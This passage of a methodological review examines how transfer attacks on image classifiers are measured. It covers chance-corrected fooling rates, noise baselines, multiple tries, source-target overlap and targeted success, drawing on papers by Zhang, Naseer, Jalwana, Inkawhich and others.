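The correction matters most for targets with few classes. If an attack lowers a two-class target's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the relative drop is 33%, but the chance-corrected drop is 75%, because the target was only 40 points above guessing. For the 200 bird species, guessing is right 0.5% of the time, so the correction makes almost no difference. When one class is much more common than the others, its share of the test set is a better floor than 1/K, because always naming that class is more accurate than guessing uniformly. The chance-corrected drop can exceed 100% if an attack pushes accuracy below the floor, which can happen because the attack may steer the target away from the right answer instead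 of making it guess.

Zhang and colleagues also report that average accuracy over the four datasets falls from 85.42% to 59.94%. None of the four had a drop close to this average of 25.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 36 points on each CIFAR set and by less than 9 on STL-10 and SVHN, so the CIFAR sets account for 87% of the total loss. An average can also hide a mixed result when two attacks are compared. One variant of the attack concentrates on the parts of the image that the source responds to most strongly. With VGG-16 as the source, this variant lowers average accuracy by a further 0.3 points, although it is stronger than the basic attack on both CIFAR sets and weaker on STL-10 and SVHN.

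Without a noise baseline, it is hard to tell whether the small drops on STL-10 and SVHN are evidence of transfer. Noise with the same budget may have lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by about 4 points, so most of the 5.6-point drop on SVHN could be what any perturbation of that size would cause. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers a partial check. They trained a generator with a bird classifier as the source, using fewer than 6,000 bird photographs, and tested it on the same four datasets.

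| Target | Drop with ImageNet source | Drop with bird source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.4 points | 11.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.8 points | 19.7 points |
| STL-10 | 8.1 points | 6.2 points |
| SVHN | 5.6 points | 4.4 points |

The ImageNet source is far more effective on the CIFAR sets but only slightly more on STL-10 and SVHN. On those two targets, most of the damage does not seem to depend on what the attacker learned from ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect because the two source networks also have different designs. A noise test on the same targets would be a more direct check.

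Zhang and colleagues report accuracy rather than the share of predictions that changed, so their results can be compared only roughly with Naseer and colleagues' fooling rates. The accuracy drop and the clean error rate together give a range for the fooling rate. On SVHN, where the target makes few errors on clean images, that range is 5.6% to 13.5%. On STL-10, it is 8.1% to 53.0%.

The bird results vary with the target's design, even though the three bird classifiers are about equally accurate on clean photographs. With VGG-16 as the source, the attack lowers accuracy from 87.35% to 32.74% on the classifier built on ResNet-50, from 86.81% to 52.99% on the SENet-154 one, and from 86.56% to 58.04% on the SE-ResNet-101 one. The results also depend on the source. Average accuracy over the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers falls from 90.85% on clean photographs to 51.07% when the generator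 is trained against VGG-16, and to 29.23% when it is trained against DenseNet-169.

Training the same generator again also changes the result. Zhang and colleagues repeated the basic attack from five random starts. The SENet-154 bird classifier's accuracy ranged from 51.48% to 53.27%, and the corresponding aircraft classifier's ranged from 57.37% to 62.02%. A difference of two points between two attacks on the aircraft classifier could come from the random start, even if the test set is large.

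### The number and fineness of the classes

If a target with K classes answers uniformly at random after the attack, each answer matches the clean one with probability 1/K. The fooling rate is then 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.5% for 200. A fooling rate of 50% could therefore mean that a two-class target's answers are now unrelated to its clean ones, but on a 200-species classifier it means that half of the answers did not change.

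Dividing the fooling rate by 1 − 1/K puts both targets on a scale where 1 corresponds to random answers. A fooling rate of 50% becomes 1.00 for two classes and 0.50 for 200. A value above 1 on a two-class target means the attack reverses answers more often than guessing would, which can do more harm than random output.

An attack can reach the same fooling rate without making the answers random. Suppose the classifier's clean answers are spread evenly over the 200 species, and the attack makes it call every photograph an albatross. Then 99.5% of the answers change, the same as with random answers. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by counting how often each label appears after the attack.

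Two lists of 200 classes can differ greatly in fineness, meaning how similar neighbouring classes are. A classifier is easier to push from one gull species to another than from a gull to a lorry. Merging similar classes can lower the fooling rate but never raise it, because every change from "gull" to another group is also a change of species, while a change of species can stay within the gull group. In the bird example, the attack changed 260 of 1,000 answers. If 180 of those changes were from one gull species to another, the fooling rate would be 26% by species and 8% with all gulls merged.

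An evaluator with a species classifier can report both rates from a single test by mapping each predicted species to its group. The species rate suits a survey that counts individual species, while the group rate is more useful for a service that only has to separate gulls from other birds.

The effect of finer labels is harder to measure by comparing different datasets. Zhang and colleagues' attack lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and more on average for the fine-category datasets than for the broad-category ones (39.8 points against 25.5, with VGG-16 as the source). But the CIFAR networks differ in clean accuracy, and the fine-category targets also have larger images, different network designs and possibly shared pretraining with the source. A noise baseline on each target helps, because noise is also likely to change more labels when a target has many similar classes.

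### Image size under a fixed budget

The benchmark's images vary in size. CIFAR and SVHN images are 32 × 32 pixels, STL-10 images are 96 × 96, and the bird, car and aircraft photographs are 448 × 448. With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR image has 3,072 values and a bird photograph has 602,112. A budget of 10 allows the same change to each value in both, but an attacker can alter 196 times as many values in the bird photograph.

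A simple model shows why this could favour an attack over noise. Suppose the target's score for a class is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of equal size w but different signs. Noise that moves every value up or down by ε shifts the score by about εw√n, because most of the effects cancel. An attack that chose the right direction for every value would shift it by εwn. A transferred attack gets only some directions right. If right choices outnumber wrong ones by a fraction r of the n values, the shift is rεwn, which is r√n times the typical effect of noise.

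With r at 1%, the attack has about half the effect of noise on a CIFAR image but nearly eight times the effect of noise on a bird photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a linear model of this kind to explain why adversarial examples exist. Real networks are not linear, and neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are too similar to be treated as independent, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect, not its size.

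Image size alone does not explain the drops that Zhang and colleagues report. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes and images of the same size, yet the drop is 36.4 points for CIFAR-10 and 5.6 for SVHN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low resolution makes a network's internal features coarser, which may widen the gap between those datasets and ImageNet.

Networks usually rescale pixel values before using them, and the rescaling differs between targets. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a change of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes about 0.08 in the input of the broad-category classifiers and about 0.17 in the input of the fine-category ones. An evaluator who applies one fixed limit after rescaling therefore gives the attacker a different real budget on each target.

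Resizing can also skew the comparison between an attack and random noise. If the evaluator adds random noise to a 448 × 448 photograph and then shrinks it to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of four pixels, the noise loses half its strength. A smooth attack pattern with the same budget loses very little, so adding both before resizing gives the attack an advantage it would not have if the evaluator added both afterwards. Either order can be correct, depending on where the attacker can interfere, but the evaluator has to add the noise and the attack at the same point.

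### Earlier attacks as the comparison

Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract an average improvement of up to 7.71% on the broad-category targets and 25.91% on the fine-category ones. Both figures are percentage points of accuracy after attack, measured against the best earlier attack. This comparison can show that a new attack is stronger than earlier ones, but not that any of them does more damage than noise. On SVHN, for example, projected gradient descent on VGG-16 leaves accuracy at 94.66%, only 1.4 points below the clean figure, so a new attack could easily beat it and still do very little damage.

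Later papers adopted the benchmark. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) tested their attack on nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers, which came from Zhang and colleagues according to the supplement, and reran the earlier attack with its published generator. Average accuracy after the earlier attack was 50.93%, close to the original 51.07%, so the two sets of results are comparable.

In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) present dSVA, an attack whose source models learned from images without labels. In the main text, they report average cross-domain gains of about 6% over earlier attacks, but do not specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion. If an earlier attack leaves the target model with 50% accuracy, a gain of 6 points would lower that to 44%, and a proportional reduction of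 6% would lower it to 47%.

A reader can sometimes check the denominator, as with Wu and colleagues' results within ImageNet. They describe the fooling rate as a share of all generated images and use 1,000 test images, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.1%. But one of the VGG-16 rates is 99.31%, which is 863 out of 869, and the other VGG-16 rates also fit a total of 869. They probably counted only the images that VGG-16 labelled correctly before the attack. That would make the figure a conditional success rate, which would not be directly comparable with Naseer and colleagues' fooling rates or with a noise baseline computed over all images.

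### Several tries per image

Nakka and Alahi give the attacker up to 40 tries per photograph, each using a different generator to alter it. To make the generators, they selected a middle layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern, and briefly trained one generator per channel to disrupt it. They ranked the generators by how well they worked on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier that is not one of the nine targets, and fully trained the best 40. The attack succeeds if the target mislabels at least one altered version, so accuracy after 40 tries is the share of photographs that the target labels correctly all 40 times.

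| Target | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack, 1 try | NAT, 1 try | NAT, 10 tries | NAT, 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine classifiers | 90.81% | 50.93% | 40.94% | 17.97% | 12.38% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 87.33% | 32.72% | 36.52% | 11.58% | 5.97% |
| Birds, SENet-154 | 86.81% | 53.04% | 37.64% | 17.14% | 12.06% |
| Birds, SE-ResNet-101 | 86.57% | 57.96% | 49.65% | 31.38% | 24.78% |

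The earlier attack in the table is Zhang and colleagues' basic version. The strongest rival in the paper, FACL, leaves an average of 44.05%. Every rival had only one try, so the fair comparison is with NAT's single-try average of 40.94%, which puts NAT 3.1 points ahead. With one try, NAT is not the best attack on any of the three classifiers built on ResNet-50. Comparing a rival's single try with NAT's 12.38% would mix the effect of better generators with the effect of more chances to succeed. An evaluator could also give rivals several tries by training their generators from different random starts.

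The extra tries help less than they would if they were independent. If each try independently left 40.94% of photographs correctly labelled, ten tries would leave about 0.01%. The measured figure is 17.97%, so many photographs resist most of the generators. Unlike a single average, running more tries shows how many photographs are hard to attack.

The comparison values also depend on the number of tries. A noise baseline for 40 tries needs 40 separate draws of noise for each photograph, and any draw that changes the label counts as a success. The chance level changes even more, because a target that guesses among 100 aircraft types is right 1% of the time on one try, but almost never on all 40. After 40 tries, NAT leaves the ResNet-50 aircraft classifier with 0.54% accuracy. This is below the 1% expected from a single guess but above the chance level for 40 tries, which is practically zero,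 so it does not show that the attack made the classifier worse than guessing.

Choosing the best generator after seeing the results is a milder form of the same problem. Nakka and Alahi report a separate fooling rate for each generator, averaged over 41 ImageNet classifiers. These rates range from 39.6% to 64.4%, and the generator ranked first in advance reaches 60.6%. An evaluator who reported only the best generator would therefore get a rate nearly 4 points higher. Counting a success whenever any of the 40 generators works on a photograph has a much larger effect, raising the average to about 81%. Nakka and Alahi fixed the order of their generators before the test, so their one-try figure does not have this problem.

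Whether several tries are realistic depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who wants to get one forbidden picture past an upload filter can submit 40 versions and needs only one to pass. An attacker who must place a single altered image in someone else's collection gets one try. Zhang and colleagues' attacker is not allowed to query the target, so they cannot test several versions and keep the one that works.

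The number of tries can also be less obvious than in NAT. *AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) uses a generator that takes a second picture as a guide. For untargeted attacks, which count as successful when the prediction changes, the guide is a random picture from any wrong class. A different guide can produce a different altered image. Li and colleagues note that an attacker could also run a targeted attack for every wrong class, though they did not test this. Against the bird classifier, that would mean up to 199 tries per photograph, giving even a weak attack many chances to change the label.

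## Checking how separate the source and target really are

An attack that beats random noise on a bird classifier may still owe part of its success to overlap between the source and target. The source model's training data, ImageNet, shares a few classes with the bird dataset, such as the indigo bunting. The two datasets may also share photographs, since both include pictures from the web. The bird classifier may have started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the researchers may have chosen the attack's settings based on its results on the birds. Any of these can raise the success rate, and a reader who doesn't know about the overlap will expect the same result on targets that lack it.

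### Shared training data and the number of classes

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that tests of transfer usually give the attacker knowledge that a real attacker would lack, particularly the target's training data and its number of classes. In most of the 18 earlier attacks they list, the source and target shared both training data and labels. In their stricter "pure" setting, the attacker may assume only that the target can give the right label for the picture under attack.

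To build source models without ImageNet's pictures, they collected about 2 million images for its 1,000 class names from services such as Flickr and Google. They chose 25 classes (24 in their tables), removed mislabeled pictures, and trained sources on 2, 14 or all of the chosen classes, with about 1,000 training pictures per class. They trained generators against groups of these sources and tested the perturbations on three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2). For comparison, they repeated the attack with ImageNet networks as the sources, so that the sources and targets shared the training data and all 1,000 classes. The table gives the average accuracy drop in percentage points, which the paper sometimes calls a fooling rate.

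| Source models | Separate data, 2 classes | Separate data, 14 classes | Separate data, 24 classes | Shared data, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

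Sharing data and classes adds 3.9, 10.4 and 13.8 points to the results of the 24-class sources. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge leads researchers to overestimate transfer. In the same figures, 81% to 93% of the drop remains without the shared data.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, because the ImageNet sources also have 1,000 classes instead of 24 and were trained on far more images. Jalwana and colleagues had collected images for all 1,000 classes, so they could have separated these effects by training a 1,000-class source on their own images.

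The number of classes has a less consistent effect. In the first group, going from 2 classes to 24 increases the drop by 20 points. Going from 14 to 24 increases it by 2.4 points in the second group but reduces it by 2.9 in the third. The 24-class sources also had more training pictures than the 14-class ones. The number of source models matters about as much as the overlap. With two-class sources, using three models instead of one raised the drop from 20.5 to 33.6 points.

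Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the test, using ImageNet networks as sources and networks trained on the collected pictures as targets. Accuracy fell by an average of 31.1 points for two-class targets, 38.0 for 14 classes and 49.9 for 25. They concluded that two-class models are inherently more robust, but measuring the drop in raw points could also produce this ranking. The two-class networks were about 92% accurate on validation pictures. If their test sets were split evenly between the two classes, their chance-corrected drop was about 73%, compared with 49% for 14 classes and 64% for 25, which would make them the least robust.

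Even the "pure" setting leaves some overlap. Fifteen of the 25 class names are also ImageNet classes. Jalwana and colleagues trained and tested the generators on only six classes, including gorilla and trailer truck, all of which are in ImageNet. The target models also share design families with the source models. The paper reports no search for images that appear in both collections, and it does not give the source models' starting weights or the perturbation budget. Its results are therefore a better guide to how much shared data helps an attack on familiar classes than to how an ImageNet attack would do on 200 bird species.

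### Pretrained weights

Developers with few labelled images usually take a network already trained on a large dataset, often ImageNet, and continue training it on the new task. The early layers, which respond to edges and textures, tend to change little. An attack that disrupts these responses in an ImageNet classifier may therefore also disrupt them in a bird classifier that started from ImageNet weights.

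Zhang and colleagues attacked different layers of the source network and found that attacks on shallow and middle layers generally transferred better to other datasets than attacks on deep layers. They took this as a sign that simple features are more similar across domains. Shared pretraining would produce that similarity, but so would training on any large collection of photographs, because most photographs contain the same kinds of edges and textures.

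The chest X-ray network in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* is a confirmed case of overlap between source and target. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) report in *CheXNet* that they took a model pretrained on ImageNet and trained the whole network on X-rays. They also normalised the X-rays with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's training images. Naseer and colleagues used CheXNet to attack ImageNet classifiers and concluded that the attack worked "without having any knowledge of data distribution or label space". Their generator needed no ImageNet photographs, but CheXNet had already been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues later described the source model as coming from the X-ray domain, without mentioning its ImageNet pretraining.

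It is unclear how much starting from ImageNet weights helped the attack. CheXNet has the same design as one target, DenseNet-121, so we might expect an attack that depended on inherited weights to do best on that target. But at a budget of 10, the X-ray generator beat noise by only 3.5 points on DenseNet-121, compared with 17.2 on VGG-19. This is weak evidence against a large effect, since VGG-19 may be easier to attack. Training the same X-ray network from random weights and repeating the attack would test this directly.

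For the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, Zhang and colleagues name the training method but not the starting weights. The method comes from Chen, Bai and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition*. Three clues suggest that the classifiers began from ImageNet weights:

- They normalise pictures with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, which a network trained from scratch has no particular reason to do.
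- The training commands that Chen and colleagues published set an option called "cls_lr_ratio" to 10. If this makes the classification layer learn ten times as fast as the rest, it is a common choice when the rest already has useful weights.
- The bird dataset has only about 30 training photographs per species, and a network starting from random weights would struggle to reach 87% accuracy with so few.

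The target classifiers therefore probably started from ImageNet-trained weights, but this is unconfirmed, and anyone using this benchmark should check the original training records. None of Zhang and colleagues' four source networks has the same design as any of the target classifiers' underlying networks, so the targets could not have inherited a source's weights. However, both may have learned from the same ImageNet pictures and labels.

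In Zhang and colleagues' test with a bird classifier as the source, the attack lowered average accuracy by 30.0 points on ImageNet classifiers, 24.9 on car classifiers and 34.1 on aircraft classifiers. All three drops are larger than those on the four broad-category datasets. A common ImageNet starting point could also explain this difference. So could image size, because the ImageNet, car and aircraft classifiers take larger images than the others.

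A claim that the attacker had "no knowledge" can be true and still mislead readers about how separate the models are. An attacker who downloads CheXNet may never look at ImageNet or its class list, but the weights still carry information learned from ImageNet. Authors should therefore state separately what the attacker knew and which data shaped each model.

### Changing only the labels

Different datasets usually differ in both pictures and labels. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, kept the pictures and changed only the labels. They studied forensic networks, which detect whether someone has edited a photograph. Their dataset contained unaltered pictures and pictures with added noise, blurring or median filtering (a kind of smoothing), each at five strengths. They labelled the pictures in three ways:

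- two classes: unaltered or edited;
- four classes: unaltered, or one of the three kinds of edit;
- sixteen classes: unaltered, or one of the fifteen combinations of edit and strength.

Zhao and Stamm trained six network designs from scratch on each of three label sets, then ran two attacks on 6,000 edited image patches. One attack changed each patch in 100 small steps, and the other used a trained generator. An attack succeeded when a network labelled an edited patch "unaltered", a class in all three label sets. The table gives success rates averaged over the six designs.

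| Source's classes | Step attack on source | Step attack on other label sets | Generator on source | Generator on other label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 0% on both | 79% | 12.2% (4 classes), 4.5% (16 classes) |
| 4 | 95% | 0% on both | 93% | 11.1% (2 classes), 5.9% (16 classes) |
| 16 | 98% | 0% on both | 91% | 25.9% (2 classes), 21.4% (4 classes) |

The step attack failed in all 36 combinations of network design, source labels and target labels, and the generator kept more than half of its original success rate in only four. Two models can therefore share their pictures, design and the class under attack without an attack transferring between them. An overlap in class names is a reason to look more closely at a result, but not proof that the overlap caused the success.

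Zhao and Stamm attribute the failure to the class definitions, but they don't report testing a network retrained with the same classes from a different random start. If the step attack also failed on that network, the labels could not be the main cause. The task may matter too, because added noise is one of the edits that these networks learn to detect, so an adversarial perturbation could itself look like an edit. Zhao and Stamm also cite Barni and colleagues, who found that attacks on forensic networks transfer poorly between designs and datasets. The result may therefore not apply to networks that recognise objects.

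In an object-recognition experiment in their supplement, Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet into two non-overlapping sets of 500 classes and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on these sets. This rules out shared class names and inherited weights. They tested transfer to unseen classes on each set's 25,000 validation photographs.

The experiment compared two losses for training the generator. One depended only on the source model's output for the altered picture, while the other also depended on its output for the clean picture. Naseer and colleagues report that the second loss gave significantly better transfer to the unseen classes, but they show the results only as a graph.

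The two sets of classes are also still related after the split. Naseer and colleagues do not explain in the supplement how they divided the classes, and a random division would put dog breeds on both sides. All the photographs come from the same collection and share its typical framing and lighting. To measure how much losing shared labels reduces attack success, an evaluator would need a second target trained on the source's 500 classes, with the same number of pictures and a similar clean accuracy. Dividing the classes by branch of the hierarchy, with all animals on one side, would be a harder test than a random split.

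### Settings chosen on the target

Researchers can also use target data without training on it. Zhang and colleagues did not let their attacker query the target, but they compared results on the target datasets when choosing the attack's settings. These settings included which layer of the source network to attack and, in a variant that randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training pictures, the average scaling value. Raising that value from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered accuracy on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers by a further 3.16 points on average, and the main results use 0.75. An attacker who could not see these results might have chosen 0.25.

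Zhang and colleagues limited this advantage by not tuning the attack separately for each dataset. With ResNet-152 as the source, for example, a shallow layer worked better against the broad-category targets and a middle layer against the fine-category ones, but they used the middle layer for both.

Naseer and colleagues adjusted parts of their attack to the type of target. Against networks trained to resist adversarial images, they stopped training the generator early, because more training weakened the attack. They also smoothed the generator's output, which helped against these networks but hurt against ordinary ones. A real attacker would have to know the target's type to make the same choices.

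An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by, for example, choosing the attack's settings on the car and aircraft classifiers and then testing once on birds. This works only if the evaluator does not adjust the attack after seeing the bird result, and it does not remove any overlap between birds and ImageNet.

### An overlap audit

Evaluators can check the other three kinds of overlap in four steps.

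| Step | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Match class names and their hierarchy | Named classes that are identical, or where one contains the other | Similar-looking classes with unrelated names; unlabelled objects in the pictures |
| Search for duplicate images | Copies that the search method is able to find | Different photographs of the same scene; copies in private training data |
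| Trace pretrained weights | An inherited start, if the training records are complete | Similar features learned independently |
| Add a target trained from scratch | Inherited weights as the cause of success on that target | Shared classes or images; effects of lower accuracy |

The evaluator should search the source's class names for parents and children of each target class, as well as exact matches. WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns that supplies ImageNet's classes, can be used for this search. Ten of Jalwana and colleagues' 25 labels have no exact match in ImageNet, but one of the ten is "bird", which includes the ImageNet classes ostrich and cock. The evaluator can then report success separately for classes that match exactly, classes with a close relative on the source's list, and the rest. "Close" needs a fixed definition, since all bird species are related at some level.

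**Duplicate images.** The target's test images need to be compared with the images used to train the source and the generator. Comparing files finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash, a short code based on an image's overall appearance, also finds many resized or recompressed copies. Comparing neural network features can find crops, but it also returns different images of similar objects, so someone has to look at the closest matches.

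After removing the duplicates, the evaluator should compute the fooling rate again. If the original rate is F and duplicates make up a share d of the test set, the rate on the remaining photographs lies between (F − d)/(1 − d), or zero if that is negative, and F/(1 − d), or 100% if that is larger. With a fooling rate of 26% and 5% duplicates, it lies between 22.1% and 27.4%, so duplicates among the test photographs could not explain most of that result. These bounds do not account for pictures that appear in both models' training data, which can make the models themselves more alike.

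**Pretrained weights.** For each model, the evaluator should record every training stage and its dataset, back to random initialization. If these records are missing, comparing the model's early layers with those of public ImageNet models may reveal a close match. A poor match doesn't rule out ImageNet pretraining, because the network may have started from a different ImageNet model or changed a lot during later training.

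The evaluator can train a second bird classifier from random weights, using the same design and photographs, and compare the attack's margin over noise on the two classifiers. If the margin is 30 points on the pretrained classifier and 12 on the new one, pretraining could account for up to 18 of the 30 points. But with so few photographs per species, the new classifier will probably be less accurate, and accuracy affects every success measure. A larger dataset would reduce this problem. A third classifier, pretrained on pictures unrelated to ImageNet, would help separate the effect of ImageNet from that of pretraining in general.

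### When overlap is realistic

Removing all overlap does not always make a test more realistic. CheXNet, a medical system, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and Rajpurkar and colleagues note that the creators of its X-ray dataset had also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet. A company building a bird-identification service from a few thousand photographs would probably do the same. An attacker could guess this without inside information and choose a source model trained on ImageNet. A test that used only targets trained from scratch could then understate the danger to the service.

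The fault in such cases is in how authors describe the result. If the training records confirm that the bird classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that an attack built on ImageNet networks can greatly lower the accuracy of such classifiers. It does not show that the attack would work equally well on an unknown domain. For example, a hospital that trained its own network from random weights on its own scans could not use the bird figures to estimate its risk.

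## Measuring targeted success when the source lacks the target class

An attacker who wants the target model to output "snake" cannot optimize for that class directly if the source model has no snake class. The evaluator can still compute the targeted success rate, but it depends on how the attacker chose a substitute objective and on which classes the evaluator tested.

### A related class as a stand-in

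In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues looked for a related source class to aim at in place of the missing one. They ran clean photographs from every source class through the target model and recorded its predictions in a table called the class correspondence matrix. A target model with a snake class but no lizard class tends to classify lizards as snakes, so "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker alters a picture so that the source model classifies it as a lizard, and the evaluator counts how often the target model classifies such pictures as snakes.

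The main tests used 30 broad classes, each combining five ImageNet classes. These were split into two sets of 15 with no class in common, and two source networks were trained on one set and six target networks on the other. This was done for two different splits. In Test 1, both sets contain related classes, including dogs, cats and vehicles. In Test 2, all the dogs are in the source's set and all the cats are in the target's, so fewer classes have an obvious counterpart.

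The perturbation budget was 16. The target model classified every starting photograph correctly, and none belonged to the chosen class. Error and targeted success are therefore both zero before the attack, and the error rate is the conditional success rate. Each result for a single target covers about 3,300 photographs.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two attacks. One pushes the source's final answer towards the stand-in class, and the other makes the source's internal features resemble those of the stand-in. The feature-based attack was much stronger. For snake via lizard, it reached 56.5% targeted success, compared with 12.3% for the output-based attack. The table gives some of its results, averaged over the six targets.

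| Test | Chosen class | Stand-in | Error rate | Targeted success | Share of errors that hit the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 86% |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 69.8% | 56.5% | 81% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% | 74% |
| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% | 47% |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% | 12% |
| 2 | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% | 11% |
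| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4% |

A target model with 15 classes can misclassify a picture in 14 ways, so if its errors were spread evenly, 7.1% of them would fall in the chosen class. With a boat as the stand-in for a large vehicle, only about 4% did. That attack made the target wrong on most photographs but did not steer it towards large vehicles. An evaluator who saw only the error rates would think the boat attack (59.9%) was nearly as successful as the lizard attack (69.8%).

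### What the error rate hides about lost labels

Inkawhich and colleagues also used ImageNet networks to attack three Places365 scene classifiers. They tested 20 pairs, each consisting of a target class in Places365 and the ImageNet class the attacker used to aim at it. In eight pairs, both datasets contain the target class, so the attacker could aim at it directly. In the other twelve, the attacker used a related ImageNet class, such as coral reef for deep ocean. The following figures are averages of their published results within each group.

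| Attack | Measure | Eight shared classes | Twelve unshared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Error rate | 88.8% | 83.7% |
| Feature-based | Targeted success | 43.7% | 26.4% |
| Output-based | Error rate | 58.2% | 57.6% |
| Output-based | Targeted success | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Without a shared class, the error rate for the feature-based attack is only 5 points lower, but targeted success is 17 points lower, a relative drop of about 40%. The error rate doesn't reflect most of this loss because a picture that misses the chosen class usually still gets one of the other 363 wrong labels. The output-based attack made the target models misclassify more than half of the photographs but almost never produced the chosen label, so the error rate is a poor measure of targeted success.

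The size of the loss is uncertain because results vary widely within each group, and the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points. Campsites, for which the attack used ImageNet's mountain tent class, had a targeted success rate of 59.5%, higher than five of the eight shared classes. The rate for barns, a class in both datasets, was only 20.9%.

The grouping is also debatable. Inkawhich and colleagues count the Places365 class "lighthouse" as unshared and pair it with ImageNet's "beacon", but ImageNet's full name for that class includes "lighthouse". Moving this pair to the shared group reduces the difference in targeted success from 17 points to 13. The groups also contain different scenes, some of which may be easier to imitate than others. A cleaner test would target the same classes twice, once with a source trained on them and once with a source trained without them.

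### What can inflate a targeted rate

**Choosing promising pairs.** Test 1 has 15 source classes and 15 target classes, which make 225 possible pairs. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the eleven pairs with the strongest correspondence. These covered nine target classes and left out butterflies, fungi, trains, big game, sports balls and computers. Targeted success averages 40.6% when we take the best stand-in for each covered class and count the two dog classes as one. The average over the whole list would be 23.2% if the attack failed completely on the six untested classes. For Places365, they tested 20 of 365 categories.

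Selecting pairs is reasonable for an attacker who only needs to succeed with some class, but the owner of a model cannot learn from it how exposed a typical class is. To measure that, an evaluator can use the matrix to choose one stand-in for each of the target model's classes before running any attack, and then report all the results. The matrix is only a rough guide, since the boat pair was among the eleven strongest.

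Building the matrix also requires access to the target. Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the attacker may submit a small number of clean images, but for Places365 they ran ImageNet's whole validation set of 50,000 images through one of the scene networks. They found that the correspondences were similar across target designs and mostly intuitive, so an attacker might need fewer images or be able to guess the correspondences. Evaluators should state how many images the target classified before the attack began.

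**Merging classes.** The highest targeted rate in Test 1, 69.2%, is for "any dog". The target model had separate classes for terriers and retrievers, and the evaluators accepted either answer. The published figures do not show how the hits were divided, but at least one of the two classes must have received 34.6% or more. Broad classes have a similar effect. For example, "snake" covers five ImageNet classes, and an attacker who needed "rock python" would find it harder to succeed. Merging is fair if the attacker would accept any answer in the group and the baseline uses the same group.

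**Choosing starting photographs.** In the snake via lizard test, targeted success was 84% for photographs of monkeys and 32% for photographs of clothing. For beetle via insect, it ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. The best starting class differed between the two tests, so an evaluator cannot correct for the effect of the starting class with a general rule. Averaging over every starting class, as Inkawhich and colleagues did in their main results, avoids the need for such a correction. Evaluators who attack only a few hand-picked photographs should report how they picked them.

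Inkawhich and colleagues also let the attacker refine each image by querying the target model. When the attack aimed for the target's snake class by using the source's lizard class, targeted success rose from 56% without queries to 76% with 500 and 86% with 1,000. A query attack that didn't use the source reached 14% with 500 queries and 41% with 1,000. A targeted success rate obtained with queries therefore measures the combined effect of transfer and search, and separating them requires the query-only result.

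**Counting pictures that already belong to the class.** *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers built on publicly available encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into features. The attacker has the same encoder as the victim but does not know what the classifier on top of it does. The attack alters each picture so that its features resemble those of one "threat image" chosen by the attacker. It succeeds if the classifier gives the altered picture and the threat image the same label.

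In many of their tests on the ten-class CIFAR-10, the targeted rate is 100% while accuracy is 10.21%. The remaining correct answers must come from pictures that already belonged to the chosen class. An accurate classifier would therefore give a targeted rate of about 10% with no attack, and one unsuccessful variant of the method scored between 10% and 11.3%. If these pictures are a tenth of the test set and keep their labels, a reported rate of 55% means the attack worked on 50% of the others. Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this inflation by excluding pictures that belonged to the chosen class.

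Targeted success also depends on how the target is defined. One attack used a threat image of a spider, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, and made the classifier give 98.02% of CIFAR-10 pictures the same label it gave the spider image. The attacker could not have known in advance what that label would be, so an evaluator should count this separately from success at producing a label the attacker named beforehand.

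### How often would the chosen answer appear anyway?

The baseline for targeted success is how often the target gives the chosen answer when the disturbance is not aimed at it. The guessing rate, 1/K, is a poor substitute, because most disturbed pictures keep their original label. Suppose the evaluator tries every class as the chosen one, never starts from a picture of that class, and has equal numbers of pictures in each class. If a disturbance produces an error rate E and does not depend on the chosen class, its average targeted success is

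E/(K − 1).

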